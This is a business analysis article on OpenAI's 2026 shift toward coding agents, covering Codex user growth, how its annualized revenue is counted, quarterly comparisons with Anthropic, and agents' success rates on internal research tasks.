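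The June figure is the last one for Codex alone. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20 percent of users were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast. Codex had begun to spread beyond programmers, as Sottiaux had predicted in March, but most of its users still wrote software.

On July 9, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, and moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app. It also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. From then on, it published a single user total for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not defined an "active" user or said how many of these users were existing ChatGPT users trying an agent for the first time.

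OpenAI was also giving away a lot of extra use. It lifted a five-hour usage limit on its paid plans and reset customers' allowances each time the total passed another million. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and Altman warned of possible disruptions. OpenAI evidently still had trouble finding enough chips for its agents more than two months after closing the Sora app.

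An outside estimate shows much slower growth. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites the data firm TickerTrends, which found that Codex grew 20.8 percent in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 5.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's combined total rose by about 120 percent between mid-July and August 21. Both figures could be right if most of the new users came for ChatGPT Work, or if TickerTrends was measuring something other than weekly users. Either way, the growth in the combined total does not mean that 20 times as many people were using OpenAI's coding agent in October as in March.

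### How much revenue comes from businesses

OpenAI president Greg Brockman said on November 4 that the company now got most of its revenue from sales to businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reported that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter.

OpenAI has not published coding's share of either figure. Businesses also buy ChatGPT for their office staff and use OpenAI's models in their own products. Demand for image models, for example, contributed to the growth in sales to developers. Meanwhile, some of Codex's revenue comes from individuals, whom OpenAI may count as consumers.

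By a rough calculation, business customers accounted for about $12.5 billion of the roughly $20 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI added over the summer. If they supplied half of the $50 billion total at the end of September, they were paying $25 billion a year, up from $12.5 billion three months earlier. OpenAI's total was over $40 billion at the end of July, and by late August it had grown about 35 percent since the quarter began, which suggests it started the quarter at around $30 billion.

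| Annualized revenue | Start of July | End of September | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | $12.5 billion | $25 billion | 100% |
| Everyone else | $17.5 billion | $25 billion | 43% |
| Total | $30 billion | $50 billion | 67% |

On these assumptions, businesses account for a little over 60 percent of the increase. Their true share is somewhat higher, because Brockman said "most" rather than half. OpenAI changed its priorities to win business customers, and it did win them. But revenue from everyone else also grew quickly, and the turn toward coding is a less obvious explanation for that growth.

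The number of people using OpenAI's agents grew much faster than business revenue. It roughly quadrupled between early June and late August alone, so many of the new users must have paid little or nothing extra. 虎嗅网 noted in August that there was no public data on how many Codex users became well-paying business customers.

### Why the $70 billion figure was misleading

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI had $70 billion in annualized revenue. In October, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the figure was almost $50 billion on OpenAI's usual basis (KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*).

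The difference comes from sales through partners. When a customer buys an AI service through a cloud provider, the provider keeps part of the price, say $20 of $100. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, whereas OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would record only its own $80 as revenue. Both companies end up with $80, and American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the company's role in the sale.

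Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the $70 billion figure counted partner sales in full because investors wanted a figure for OpenAI that they could compare with Anthropic's. It was reasonable for that purpose, but it exaggerated OpenAI's growth. Sales had doubled in the seven months since February, when they were $25 billion, but the $70 billion figure made them appear to have nearly tripled.

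Even the $50 billion is partly a projection. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines its subscription revenue with a forecast of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent use. A busy month for coding agents can therefore raise the figure before customers have paid for a year of such use, which makes quarterly revenue a more reliable measure.

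### Anthropic's results

OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and almost 50 percent to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's figures come from its stock market listing documents, as summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figures below are calculated from the two companies' growth rates.

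| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

OpenAI was still slightly ahead in revenue when Simo warned staff about Anthropic. In the first full quarter after her message, Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent and passed OpenAI's. Brockman later called the first half of the year very difficult, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026). In the third quarter the two companies grew at about the same rate, a large improvement for OpenAI, but the gap between them widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion.

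The gap is smaller if both companies count partner sales the same way. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) confirms in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic's listing documents record sales through cloud marketplaces in full. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full raised its annualized revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion, or 40 percent. If that ratio held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion, 17 percent less than Anthropic's instead of 41 percent less. The ratio may have been different earlier in the year, so it isn't safe to use it to adjust the other quarters.

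Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, 虎嗅网 reported. That was probably only about a quarter of Anthropic's total. Anthropic earned more from selling its models to other companies, some of which presumably use them for coding too. Even a published revenue figure for Codex might therefore leave out much of what OpenAI earns from programming.

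The companies have also been competing on price. Hours after OpenAI announced seven million agent users in July, Anthropic extended a promotional price for one of its models and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent, according to 董. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52 percent, assuming customers had bought as much at the higher prices.

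Anthropic was much closer to making money. Its operating profit was 15 percent of revenue, excluding share-based pay and some charitable costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which also excludes share-based pay, was 109 percent of revenue, down from 150 percent in the previous quarter. But the loss itself grew by $0.8 billion while quarterly revenue grew by $3.3 billion, so costs must have risen by $4.1 billion. Some of that increase was probably for training future models, so it is impossible to tell whether the new customers were profitable.

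### The flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20 percent below its plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Forlini and Landymore. That implies a plan of about $62 billion. OpenAI's sources told the *Journal* that customers had not increased their spending, and put at least some of the blame on GPT-6.2, its newest model.

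Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by how well it operated a computer. This was an awkward result eight months after OpenAI had made coding a priority. But GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it can hardly explain why revenue didn't grow in October.

Competition may explain more. Anthropic had been competing for the same business customers all year. Forlini reports that Google's latest model, Neon, has been taking market share since late November, and that Amazon released a well-received open model in early December, but both came too late to have much effect on these figures. The two flat months suggest that the summer's new customers had not committed to spending more, but two months are too few to prove Benedict Evans right about AI models becoming a commodity.

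In response to the report, OpenAI said its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw opportunities in cybersecurity. Advertising depends on a large audience, much of which uses ChatGPT for free. Although OpenAI had closed Sora, it was not relying only on coding and business customers.

### Agents in OpenAI's own research

Codex could also benefit OpenAI internally by helping its researchers develop better models. By June, 98 percent of the company's employees were using Codex agents, according to *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026). That figure comes from OpenAI itself and is not very informative, since employees of a company that makes a coding agent can be expected to use it.

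OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, is more useful because it covers completed work. Staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents finished an estimated 46 percent of these without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

The doubling may have saved researchers much more than twice as much time. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and it takes 20 minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result. If failed attempts are worthless, each attempt saves on average

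0.23 × 180 minutes − 20 minutes ≈ 21 minutes in March,

0.46 × 180 minutes − 20 minutes ≈ 63 minutes in October.

The time saved per task triples because the time spent explaining and checking stays the same. The 20 minutes for explaining and checking is an assumption. If it were 45 minutes, using an agent would have taken the researcher longer than working without one in March, but would have saved time in October.

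The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Better serving code would let OpenAI handle more customers with the same chips, so the agents were still weak in an area where the company badly needed help.

They were also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models, but the chips could otherwise serve paying customers. Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up discovery, especially when experiments have to wait for chips.

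### What else could explain the results

The timing is only moderate evidence that the change of priorities paid off. OpenAI announced the change internally in March, had a poor second quarter, and recovered after releasing GPT-5.6 in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, credits competitive new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also mentions newer models and business products.

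These causes are hard to separate. Moving chips and staff to coding may have helped OpenAI release better models sooner. If so, the new models are part of how the decision worked, rather than a competing explanation. But OpenAI would have released new models in 2026 anyway, and they would presumably have been good at programming.

The whole market was growing too. Anthropic, which had made no such change, grew about 47 percent in the third quarter, only slightly less than OpenAI. The change may still have helped OpenAI, which had been growing far more slowly than Anthropic in the spring and might otherwise have continued to fall behind.

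Freeing Sora's chips probably had only a small direct effect on revenue, though nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the app. By the earlier estimate, Sora used about 21,000 chips, which would need 63 megawatts at 3 kilowatts each. OpenAI was earning about $10.5 billion a year per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and at that rate those chips would bring in about $660 million a year. That is less than 3 percent of the $25 billion increase in annualized revenue between February and September. If closing Sora made a large difference, it must have done so in other ways, such as sparing OpenAI the cost of training the next video model or letting managers concentrate on fewer products.

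### What OpenAI would need to disclose

The most useful figures for OpenAI to publish first would be quarterly revenue from Codex, ChatGPT Work, other business services, consumer subscriptions and advertising. They would show whether coding led the summer's growth and whether it caused the autumn's stagnation. The number of paying Codex customers, and how many of them renew, would show whether the 40 million users are turning into a lasting business.

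To judge the decision to move chips, outsiders would also need to know how much each product earns per hour of chip time. An average could mislead them. If Codex earns an average of $6 per hour of chip time, but the chips added in the summer mostly served people who had already paid a flat fee, those chips may have added almost no revenue.

OpenAI could use its own records to estimate whether the concentration on coding paid off. When it lifted the usage limits in July, many customers received more computing power for the same price. If they later bought larger subscriptions or stayed longer than earlier customers had, the extra chips were probably a good investment. OpenAI's accounts for the listing may well divide revenue into broad categories, but companies rarely disclose what each product earns per chip.
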